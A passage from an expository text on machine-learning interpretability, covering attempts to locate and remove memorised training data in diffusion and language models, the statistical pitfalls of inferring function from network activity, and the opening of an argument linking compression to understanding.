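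Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, studied Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 500 prompts that other researchers had linked to memorised pictures. Some prompts produce a copy of the whole picture. Others produce only a template, such as the same phone case with a different pattern on it. (For such partial copies, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, study "where" in yet another sense, by mapping which regions of the generated picture are memorised.)

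The generator reads the prompt through cross-attention layers, which pass information from the words to the developing picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched there for the units behind each copy, using a method they call NeMo:

1. They recorded how active each unit normally is on prompts that don't lead to copies.
2. For a memorised prompt, they switched off the units with the most unusual activity. They added more until the generator stopped heading for the same picture from different random starting noise.
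3. They switched the units back on, by layer and then one by one, and kept only those whose return brought the copying back.

The method found a median of 4 units per fully copied picture and 21 per template. For 28 prompts, a single unit was enough. Switching off the units reduced the similarity between the output and the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off random units in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. Pictures for other prompts stayed about as good as before, even with 750 units switched off.

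However, the units can't each contain a picture. Two of them accounted for 17 per cent of the fully copied pictures, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A unit in these layers also passes on only one number for each token of the prompt, which is far too little to describe a photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the units trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

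Several of the same researchers then checked whether the pictures were still in the network (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Dori*). They tested NeMo and a second method, Wanda, which removes individual weights that are large and receive strong activations on memorised prompts. After applying each method, they tried to generate the fully copied pictures from the original prompts and from other inputs. They counted a picture as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts came close to it.

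| Generator | Treatment | Reproduced from the original prompts | Reproduced from other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Before any treatment, the original prompts reproduced 98 per cent of the pictures in v1.4. NeMo had therefore mostly broken the connection between the prompts and the pictures, but nearly all the pictures remained in the model.

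The other inputs might have supplied the pictures themselves, so Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested pictures that the generator had not memorised. The same amount of searching reproduced at most 2 per cent of them. A much longer search can find an input for almost any picture, so the result depends on keeping the search short, but the difference between 99 and 2 per cent is hard to explain unless the network had kept the memorised pictures.

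The researchers also found 100 different inputs that all led to one memorised picture. The activations for these inputs differed about as much as those for prompts that led to 100 different pictures. When the researchers applied NeMo and Wanda to each input separately, the methods selected different weights each time. For Wanda, the overlap between two selections was below 60 per cent in most layers. NeMo's selections seemed to agree better, but it selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which the researchers counted as perfect agreement.

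Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation in these generators isn't local. Their evidence clearly shows that the units NeMo finds depend on the input, so those units can't be the only ones that matter for the picture. It is weaker evidence that the picture itself is spread across the whole network, because different inputs could take different routes through the early layers and still use the same weights further on.

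Changing all the weights worked much better. The researchers trained the generator to respond to the troublesome inputs with similar pictures that were not copies, and mixed in ordinary training pictures to preserve its other abilities. Afterwards, other inputs could reproduce only 2 per cent of the memorised pictures in v1.4 and 6 per cent in v2.0, with no loss of image quality. Training a small adapter instead of the full set of weights did not work. As with the edited facts in GPT-J, though, a successful change doesn't show where the information was stored, because training may have changed many weights that had nothing to do with the memorised pictures.

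### Why memorised examples lie in flat directions

These attempts to remove memories switched off particular units or weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead divided the weights by direction, meaning a pattern of changes to many weights at once. The loss is curved in a direction if it rises quickly when the weights move that way, and flat if it hardly rises.

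The memory made of four numbers shows why this might separate common patterns from rare ones. It stored v₁ = (1, 1) under the key k₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and v₂ = (1, −1) under k₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Suppose 99 per cent of its inputs are k₁ and 1 per cent are k₂, and the loss is half the squared error of the output. If we add εuk₂ᵀ to the matrix, where u is any list of length 1, the output for k₂ shifts by εu and its loss rises by ½ε². The output for k₁ stays the same, because the keys are at right angles. The curvature is the second derivative of the loss with respect to ε:

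| Change to the matrix | Curvature for k₁ | Curvature for k₂ | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| εuk₁ᵀ | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| εuk₂ᵀ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The second direction is as curved as it can be for the input k₂ alone, but almost flat when averaged over all inputs. Earlier studies looked at examples one at a time and found especially sharp curvature around memorised ones. Merullo and colleagues point out that the sharp direction is different for each memorised example, so each one has little effect on the average. Directions that many examples share remain curved in the average.

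To remove the flat direction from the matrix, we subtract v₂k₂ᵀ, which leaves [[0.6, 0.8], [0.6, 0.8]]. This matrix still returns (1, 1) for k₁, but it returns (0, 0) for k₂. The subtraction changes all four entries but removes only one memory, which we couldn't do by deleting entries one at a time.

In a language model, nobody knows the keys, and measuring the curvature exactly would require a number for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC:

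1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each MLP matrix W, they recorded the activations a that entered it and the error signals g that training would send back to its output.
2. They averaged the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. They found the main directions of both, much as eigenfaces are the main directions in a set of photographs. Each direction vⱼ of A has a strength μⱼ, and each direction uᵢ of G has a strength λᵢ.
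4. They rewrote W as a sum of pieces, each a multiple of uᵢvⱼᵀ, and estimated the curvature of each piece as λᵢμⱼ.
5. They kept the most curved pieces until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

In the small example, A's main directions are k₁ and k₂, with strengths 0.99 and 0.01. The method can therefore find the rare direction, k₂, without any information about what the memory stored under it.

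### What the flat directions contained

Merullo and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and edited three of its 32 layers. They tested it on passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens, and on famous quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply. They compared it with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits a matrix into directions by how strongly the matrix acts along them, and the researchers removed the weakest directions.

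| Method | Passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Removing flat directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those in its list but much less well on the quotations, which it had not trained on. Apparently, it did not switch off the weights that memorised text in general depends on. Removing flat directions affected both kinds of text. This method needs no list of passages, though the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

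SVD did about equally well on this model without measuring curvature, which weakens the case that curvature is essential. The two methods differed more on a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, where quotation completions fell to 27.7 per cent with the curvature method and 39.6 per cent with SVD.

The method also worked on an image classifier trained on data in which 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The share of mislabelled pictures to which the classifier gave the memorised label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the share it classified correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had evidently learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled pictures correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding what it had learned.

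The edit had side effects in the language model. Merullo and colleagues measured how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The flat directions therefore contained more than recitations. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent of its original level, while accuracy in naming a country's largest city hardly changed. This fits the explanation based on averages, since fewer texts use the directions that a rare fact depends on. However, the ranking of facts by frequency is approximate, because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

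The damage to arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it uses only for arithmetic. Both would look flat on average, and Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. So a direction can be flat without storing a memory, if the model doesn't need it for most of the text.

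The method also cannot remove one chosen example, because it removes many rarely used things at once. Nobody can use it to delete a telephone number while keeping an equally rare fact. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text completely. When they varied the position of the prompts, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect further training to bring some passages back.

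Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, found a similar division in adapters for image generators. They trained adapters on data that included 50 pictures repeated 50 times each, then split the resulting weights into directions that were close to the original generator's main directions and directions that were not. An adapter with only the close directions copied the repeated pictures no more than the original generator did, and its pictures still looked good. When they kept only the other directions, the adapter still copied and produced worse pictures. This separation may be cleaner than any in a full model, because adapters are small and train on few pictures.

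### Why ordinary text is harder to remove

Wrong labels and random strings are unrelated to the general patterns in the data, so they may be unusually easy to separate from everything else. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this with a language model trained on simple children's stories. In one version, the researchers repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times each. In another, the repeated stories had random tokens attached. They then tried to find and switch off the units responsible for the memorisation, using two methods, one of them similar to the score used to identify knowledge neurons.

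That method removed the random strings with little harm to the rest of the model. It removed less of the memorised ordinary stories and did more damage. The other method, pruning, damaged the model considerably in both cases, and more with the ordinary stories.

Ghosal and colleagues think a network memorises ordinary text partly with the same features it uses to process language. To reproduce a story about a dog, for example, it can use its general features for dogs and grammar and add only the story's details. They proved that ordinary training of a simplified linear network doesn't reach the solution that separates memorised details from general features. The proof doesn't cover full language models, but it is consistent with what they observed.

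This may also help explain the difference between the experiments. Memorising a wrong label takes only a small exception to what the network has otherwise learned, so researchers can reverse it by switching off a few units. Reproducing a page of normal prose relies on much of what the model has learned, so there may be no set of units that stores only that page.

### Giving memories their own units

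If training doesn't separate memories by itself, designers can try to make it do that. Maini and colleagues developed example-tied dropout, a method for image classifiers in which some units in each layer are always active. Each training picture also has a small set of memory units, which are active only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the researchers switch off all the memory units.

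| Pictures | Labels reproduced before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Handwritten digits, wrong labels | 100% | 0.1% |
| Handwritten digits, correct labels | 100% | 99.2% |
| House numbers, wrong labels | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| House numbers, correct labels | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Most of the correctly labelled pictures that the network forgot were unusual or ambiguous, and some turned out to have wrong labels in the original collection. The network had probably memorised these too. A network trained with ordinary dropout still reproduced 99.5 per cent of the wrong labels.

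For text, the most direct approach is to confine memorised examples to chosen units during training, and it fails. Ghosal and colleagues divided a language model's units into memory units, whose weights only repeated stories could change, and general units, whose weights only the other stories could change. The model learned language less well because the general units could learn nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memory units also harmed the model, and the harm grew as training went on. Both groups had been active throughout training, so the general units had adapted to the memory units' output.

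Memorisation sinks avoid both problems. In the small model, 70 per cent of the MLP units are general units, which are active for every text and so learn from all of them, including the repeated ones. The other 30 per cent are sinks. Each text has an identifier that determines which sinks are active when the model trains on it, so the same sinks are active each time the text appears. The general units can't rely on any particular sink because different ones are active for different texts.

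This doesn't prevent the general units from memorising, but it makes memories less likely to last there. Many texts reinforce a general pattern, but training on other texts tends to overwrite details found in only one. An ordinary network relearns those details each time the text returns. With sinks, the details last longer in units that other texts seldom change. The text's loss then stays low, so further training on it does less to store the details in the general units again.

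After training, Ghosal and colleagues switched off all the sinks. In the small experiment, the loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorised them. They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on up to 2 billion tokens, mostly web text. Switching off their sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained with the repetitions.

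The separation is therefore only partial, and the general units still hold some information about the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether anyone could extract the stories from what remains. The method also requires each text to have the same identifier every time it appears. It still worked when 10 per cent of identifiers were wrong, but much less well when 50 per cent were. Keeping identifiers consistent could be difficult on the open web, where copies of a page often differ slightly.

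The experiments also removed every sink at once, not just the sinks for one story. There are far fewer sinks than texts, so many texts share each sink, and switching off one story's sinks would damage the model's memory of others. Developers could use sinks to remove repeated texts in general, but they would need a different arrangement to delete a single page.

### A memory with addresses

A different design gives a language model a table in which to look things up. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe such a table, Engram, which researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. Training fills the table along with the rest of the weights, but the words of the text determine which rows the model uses:

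1. At each token, the model takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula turns each of these short sequences into several row numbers.
3. The model fetches those rows, which are lists of numbers.
4. A gate compares them with the current activations and reduces their influence if they don't fit the context.
5. The model adds the result to the token's list of numbers.

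The same phrase always leads to the same rows, so this part of the model has addresses. But there are far more possible phrases than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. Using several rows for each phrase reduces the confusion, since two phrases rarely share all of them.

Cheng and colleagues compared models with the same total number of weights and the same number used per token. The baseline kept its spare weights in alternative MLP blocks, like those of Kimi K3. Moving about 20 to 25 per cent of those spare weights into the table gave the lowest loss. Moving more than that raised the loss again, because a table can't do the blocks' calculations.

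They then trained two models with 26.7 billion weights, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in the table.

| Benchmark | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

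The two sets of short factual questions improved least, whereas we would expect them to improve most if the table had mainly become a store of facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table saves the early layers the work of recognising phrases. They cite an analysis of an ordinary model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, the first layers represented only the country, the next ones represented a royal title, and the sixth represented the person. With a table, the model can fetch information about the whole phrase near the start and use the remaining layers for other work. Consistent with this, the activations in layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it.

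The addresses also cover only two or three tokens. A row can respond to "Space Needle", but no row belongs to a particular page, or to a question that describes the building without naming it. Emptying the rows for "Space Needle" could disturb other phrases that share them, and it would not change the other 21 billion weights, which were trained on the same texts.

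## What does activity in one part of a network show?

Few networks have a memory with addresses, so researchers usually have to infer what a part does. They often rely on its activity, which is the easiest thing to measure, but this can mislead them. For example, they may see that a unit responds strongly to faces and conclude that it is a face unit, and that the network is processing a face whenever the unit is active. Neuroscientists have reasoned this way about brain scans for decades and have also worked out how the reasoning fails.

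### From activity back to function

Suppose a unit is active for 90 per cent of faces and 20 per cent of other pictures, and that 10 per cent of all pictures show faces. Out of 1,000 pictures, we would expect these numbers:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other pictures | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

When the unit is active, the picture shows a face in 90 of 270 cases, or one in three. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

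P(face | active) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

The activity is still evidence, since it raises the probability of a face from 10 to 33 per cent. The strength of this evidence is the ratio 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, called the Bayes factor, which multiplies the odds of a face from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 2. If half the pictures showed faces, 82 per cent of the pictures that activated the unit would show faces. If faces stayed at 10 per cent but the unit responded to only 1 per cent of other pictures, the figure would be 91 per cent. So we can't interpret the unit's activity without knowing how often it responds to other things and how common faces are.

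Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. For example, researchers often take activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, as a sign that someone is using language. Poldrack measured the strength of this evidence in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). In a database of brain imaging results, Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8 per cent). The Bayes factor is 2.3, which by a common convention is weak evidence. If the probability that language was involved started at 50 per cent, activity in Broca's area would raise it to 69 per cent.

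Smaller regions were more informative, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. In an artificial network, though, narrowing the region to a single unit may not help, because with superposition one unit can respond to several unrelated features.

### The dead salmon

Reverse inference assumes that the activity is real. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small boxes into which a scanner divides its image, for a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest. Sixteen voxels passed the test, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

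At the threshold used, p < 0.001, about one test in 1,000 passes by chance, so 8,064 voxels should produce about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like an active region. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. Analysis software included such corrections as standard, but in a later article on the same scan, Bennett and colleagues found that 26 per cent of comparable studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one.

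Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that the salmon scan shows only what happens without a correction for multiple comparisons, though people often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable. The team scanned a second dead fish and got the same results, with false clusters before the correction and none after. Searches for face units also test many units, so some can pass by chance, although Baek and colleagues found several times as many face units in untrained networks as chance alone would produce.

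Strict thresholds can make activity look more localised than it is. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, a standard brain map showed a single active cluster on the right side. When they also displayed the results just below the threshold, a similar response appeared on the left. In another dataset, leaving out one participant reduced the number of clusters by 25 per cent in one case and increased it by 18 per cent in another. A list of face units also depends on a cut-off, and the units just below it may be doing nearly the same thing.

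### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on BERT, the language model in which other researchers had looked for knowledge neurons. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They looked in every layer for directions of activity that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

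The correlations are like the active voxels in the salmon, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's success needs another explanation. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent list of numbers, so a probe can learn which words appear in favourable reviews although the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

This means that guessing is the wrong baseline for a probe. Méloux and colleagues instead compared trained models with 100 copies whose weights they had randomised, and calculated

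p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

If none of the 100 copies matches the trained model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. They tested three properties:

| Property | Model | Layers better than guessing | Layers better than the random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All | Middle layers |
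| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | All | Final layers |

For the places, the random copies kept the trained model's table of word vectors and randomised only the layers above it. A probe could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38 per cent after they had passed through all the random layers. Someone who probed only the last layer of the trained model could easily conclude that the layer had added geographic information that was already in its input.

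A layer can fail this test and still have the property, because the test measures what the trained layers add. Méloux and colleagues say that, for parts of speech, much of the information is already in the word vectors and remains after the vectors pass through random layers.

They group the ways such studies fail into four kinds. The second and third examples below come from other research on localisation.

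| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Noise or a large number of tests produces the result | The uncorrected correlations with sentiment in random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Looking for a "gender unit" in the face network of Parde and colleagues, where information about gender was spread thinly over many units |
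| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | An answer that either of two parts could produce alone |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another | Reading sentiment from activations and concluding that the network computes it |

Larger samples and corrections reduce estimation error, and random networks expose many of the mismatches. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, because measuring the same things more precisely doesn't remove it.

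### How much of the work does the probe do?

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 categories such as singular noun or adjective. They made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the categories are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

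| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points, but it also lets the probe learn almost any arbitrary list of categories. The probe's 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

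Considering selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network stores information. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

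The probe predicts parts of speech most accurately from ELMo's first layer, and does hardly better on the second layer than on an untrained one. But it may do well on the first layer because it can easily identify the word, and most words usually have the same part of speech. That shortcut works less well on the second layer, so the probe there probably relies more on something ELMo learned about grammar.

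*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompting-based probe got 74 per cent of random categories right and was the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the study had indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures give the objection some support, since the same type of probe scored between 65 and 76 per cent on the control task, depending on the activations it used.

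A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting an activation's position. To test for this, the researchers also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

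None of these controls shows that the network uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode a property, but a network can encode a property without using it.

### Features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that sparse autoencoders also produce features that seem meaningful in random networks. This happens even though sparse autoencoders use no labels, which might seem to make them less likely to find what the researcher expects. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To score a feature, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it. They then gave the model other texts with some tokens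 marked, and it used the description to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the feature.

The scores for random and trained networks were often close, especially in the largest model, though in the smallest model the trained network did better. When the researchers gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing. Good scores therefore seem to require a consistent list for each token, but not learning.

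The standard scores didn't reflect a difference between the features of random and trained networks. In random networks, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and they cite a chess study in which the method extracted considerably more from trained networks than from random ones.

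These results suggest that measures of activity favour simple properties, such as which word is present, because those are easy to find anywhere in a network. They also favour whatever changes the activity most. In the face network that Parde and colleagues studied, someone who kept only the strongest directions would have seen mostly identity and could have wrongly concluded that the layer hardly represented gender.

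### Readable, used or stored

The three meanings of "where" correspond to three claims that are easy to confuse: that a property can be read from a part's activations, that the network uses the part, and that the part's weights store what the network learned.

Only the first claim holds for random BERT. Sentiment can be read from its activity, but the network has no behaviour that could depend on sentiment, and its weights store nothing from any film review. A network can also use a part that stores nothing relevant, such as an attention layer that only carries information from "Needle" to the end of the sentence.

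Claims about what a network stores need evidence about its training. Le and colleagues trained a network again without faces. This can show that some of the original weights held information learned from faces, but not which weights. Researchers can be sure where learned information is stored when they control which weights change, as Zhao and colleagues did by training only the last layer. Nobody has this control over a fact that a finished language model learned along with everything else.

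### Why interventions don't settle the matter

Switching a part off tests whether the network uses it, which no probe can do. But networks often have more than one way to produce the same output. In a very small example from Méloux and colleagues, two units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
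|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off A or B alone suggests that neither unit matters. Someone who looks for the smallest part that can do the job alone will find A or B, depending on where they start. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two units are interchangeable. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn while X is 0 shows that both are connected to the output. If the network used only B, forcing A to 1 would change nothing, but it changes the output, and so does forcing B to 1.

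McGrath and colleagues found such compensation in language models and named it the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The six units that Shilov and colleagues linked to the word "an" compensate for each other in the same way. So if ablating a part has no effect, that is weak evidence that the part is unimportant.

An intervention can also mislead by having an effect. In patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another, sometimes only along one direction instead of for whole units. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can activate a route the network doesn't normally use. Here is how it can happen with three units:

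- Unit 1 copies the input, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 is always 0, although the output would respond to it.
- Unit 3 copies the input, and the output depends on it.

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

With an input of 0, the units are (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. With an input of 1, they are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Now we run the network on 0 and patch in activity from the run on 1.

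| What we patch | Units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (½, ½, 0) | 1 |

The last patch changes the output as much as patching unit 3 does, even though unit 3 stays at 0. Unit 1 supplies the information about the input, and the patch spreads half of it to unit 2, which is never active in a normal run. An experimenter who tried only this direction would conclude that it carries the input to the output. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone has no effect, which reveals the mistake.

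### A chip whose workings were known

These methods are hard to judge on a brain or a language model because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers and the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

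Jonas and Kording first removed each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases, all three games still started, and in 1,560 cases, none did. The other 385 transistors were necessary for only one or two of the games, so an experimenter might conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need during the test and another did not.

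Recording activity was no more reliable. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. They had no direct role in setting that brightness, though a neuroscientist could reasonably call them brightness detectors. Jonas and Kording think the apparent link probably came from differences between stages of a game.

The methods did find some true things. When the researchers reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, two of them matched its clock signals and another matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. A test of which regions influence others correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But when the chip was running the game Pitfall, the test missed the influence in the other direction. Even the correct findings did not explain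 how the chip computes.

Unlike a trained network, the chip was designed by engineers. Almost half of its transistors were individually essential, whereas networks often tolerate the loss of a unit. The lesions were less informative partly because starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. The same problem affects the units that Prince and colleagues switched off, since recognising a seat belt may involve recognising people, edges, fabric and cars.

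### What a claim about location should survive

These failures suggest five checks for anyone who says that a network handles or stores something in a particular part:

1. Repeat the whole analysis on networks of the same design with random weights. Untrained networks can contain units that seem to prefer faces.
2. Choose the units with one set of inputs and measure them with another. Otherwise, the noise that helped a unit get selected also inflates its score.
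3. Vary the inputs. The weights that Kowalczuk and colleagues could link to a memorised picture depended on the input.
4. Test both necessity and sufficiency. Switch the part off to see whether the behaviour stops, and keep or restore only that part to see whether the behaviour survives. Try combinations of parts as well, because of redundancy.
5. Do the same to other parts, including random groups of the same size. Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact worked about as well in layers that causal tracing had not picked out.

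Many researchers think the methods are sound if they include checks like these. Poldrack called reverse inference an imperfect tool rather than rejecting it, and suggested strengthening it with evidence from behaviour, such as reaction times. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain imaging study, calls it too pessimistic to treat all reverse inferences as invalid. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* offers a more practical reply, which is to combine many studies with different tasks and test directly how accurately brain activity predicts the mental process. For the face unit at the start of this section, that would mean measuring its responses to other things as well as to faces.

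The checks can be done with little computation. Méloux and colleagues note that 20 random copies are enough to reach p < 0.05, and that researchers can randomise a finished model instead of training a new one. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. Others prefer to judge an explanation by its usefulness, for example in correcting a model's errors. Méloux and colleagues sympathise, but reply that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison with random networks.

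Redundancy is the hardest problem to check for. Forcing unit A or B to 1 gave the answer because we already knew where both routes were. In a large network, alternative routes may be active only in certain contexts, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

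## Can understanding be read from the inside of a network?

Researchers who knew what every part of a network does might still disagree about whether it understands anything. According to one well-known argument, they don't need to look inside, because a system can't compress varied data very well without understanding the data.

### The argument from compression

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter runs a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, the same file that Delétang and colleagues used to test language models. The record is about 110 megabytes. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, says that "Being able to compress well is closely related to intelligence". The John Templeton Foundation's description of the contest explains that this is because compressing data requires finding regularities in it.

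Suppose we want to store every sum on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113 needs a few hundred bits at most. The shortest description of the table contains the rule for producing it, and that rule also gives the right answer for sums missing from the table.

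Delétang and colleagues, who include Hutter, describe a general version of this idea. The Solomonoff predictor averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. The probability it assigns to any data is therefore at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that program assigns, which means that

bits needed by the predictor ≤ bits needed by the program + ℓ.

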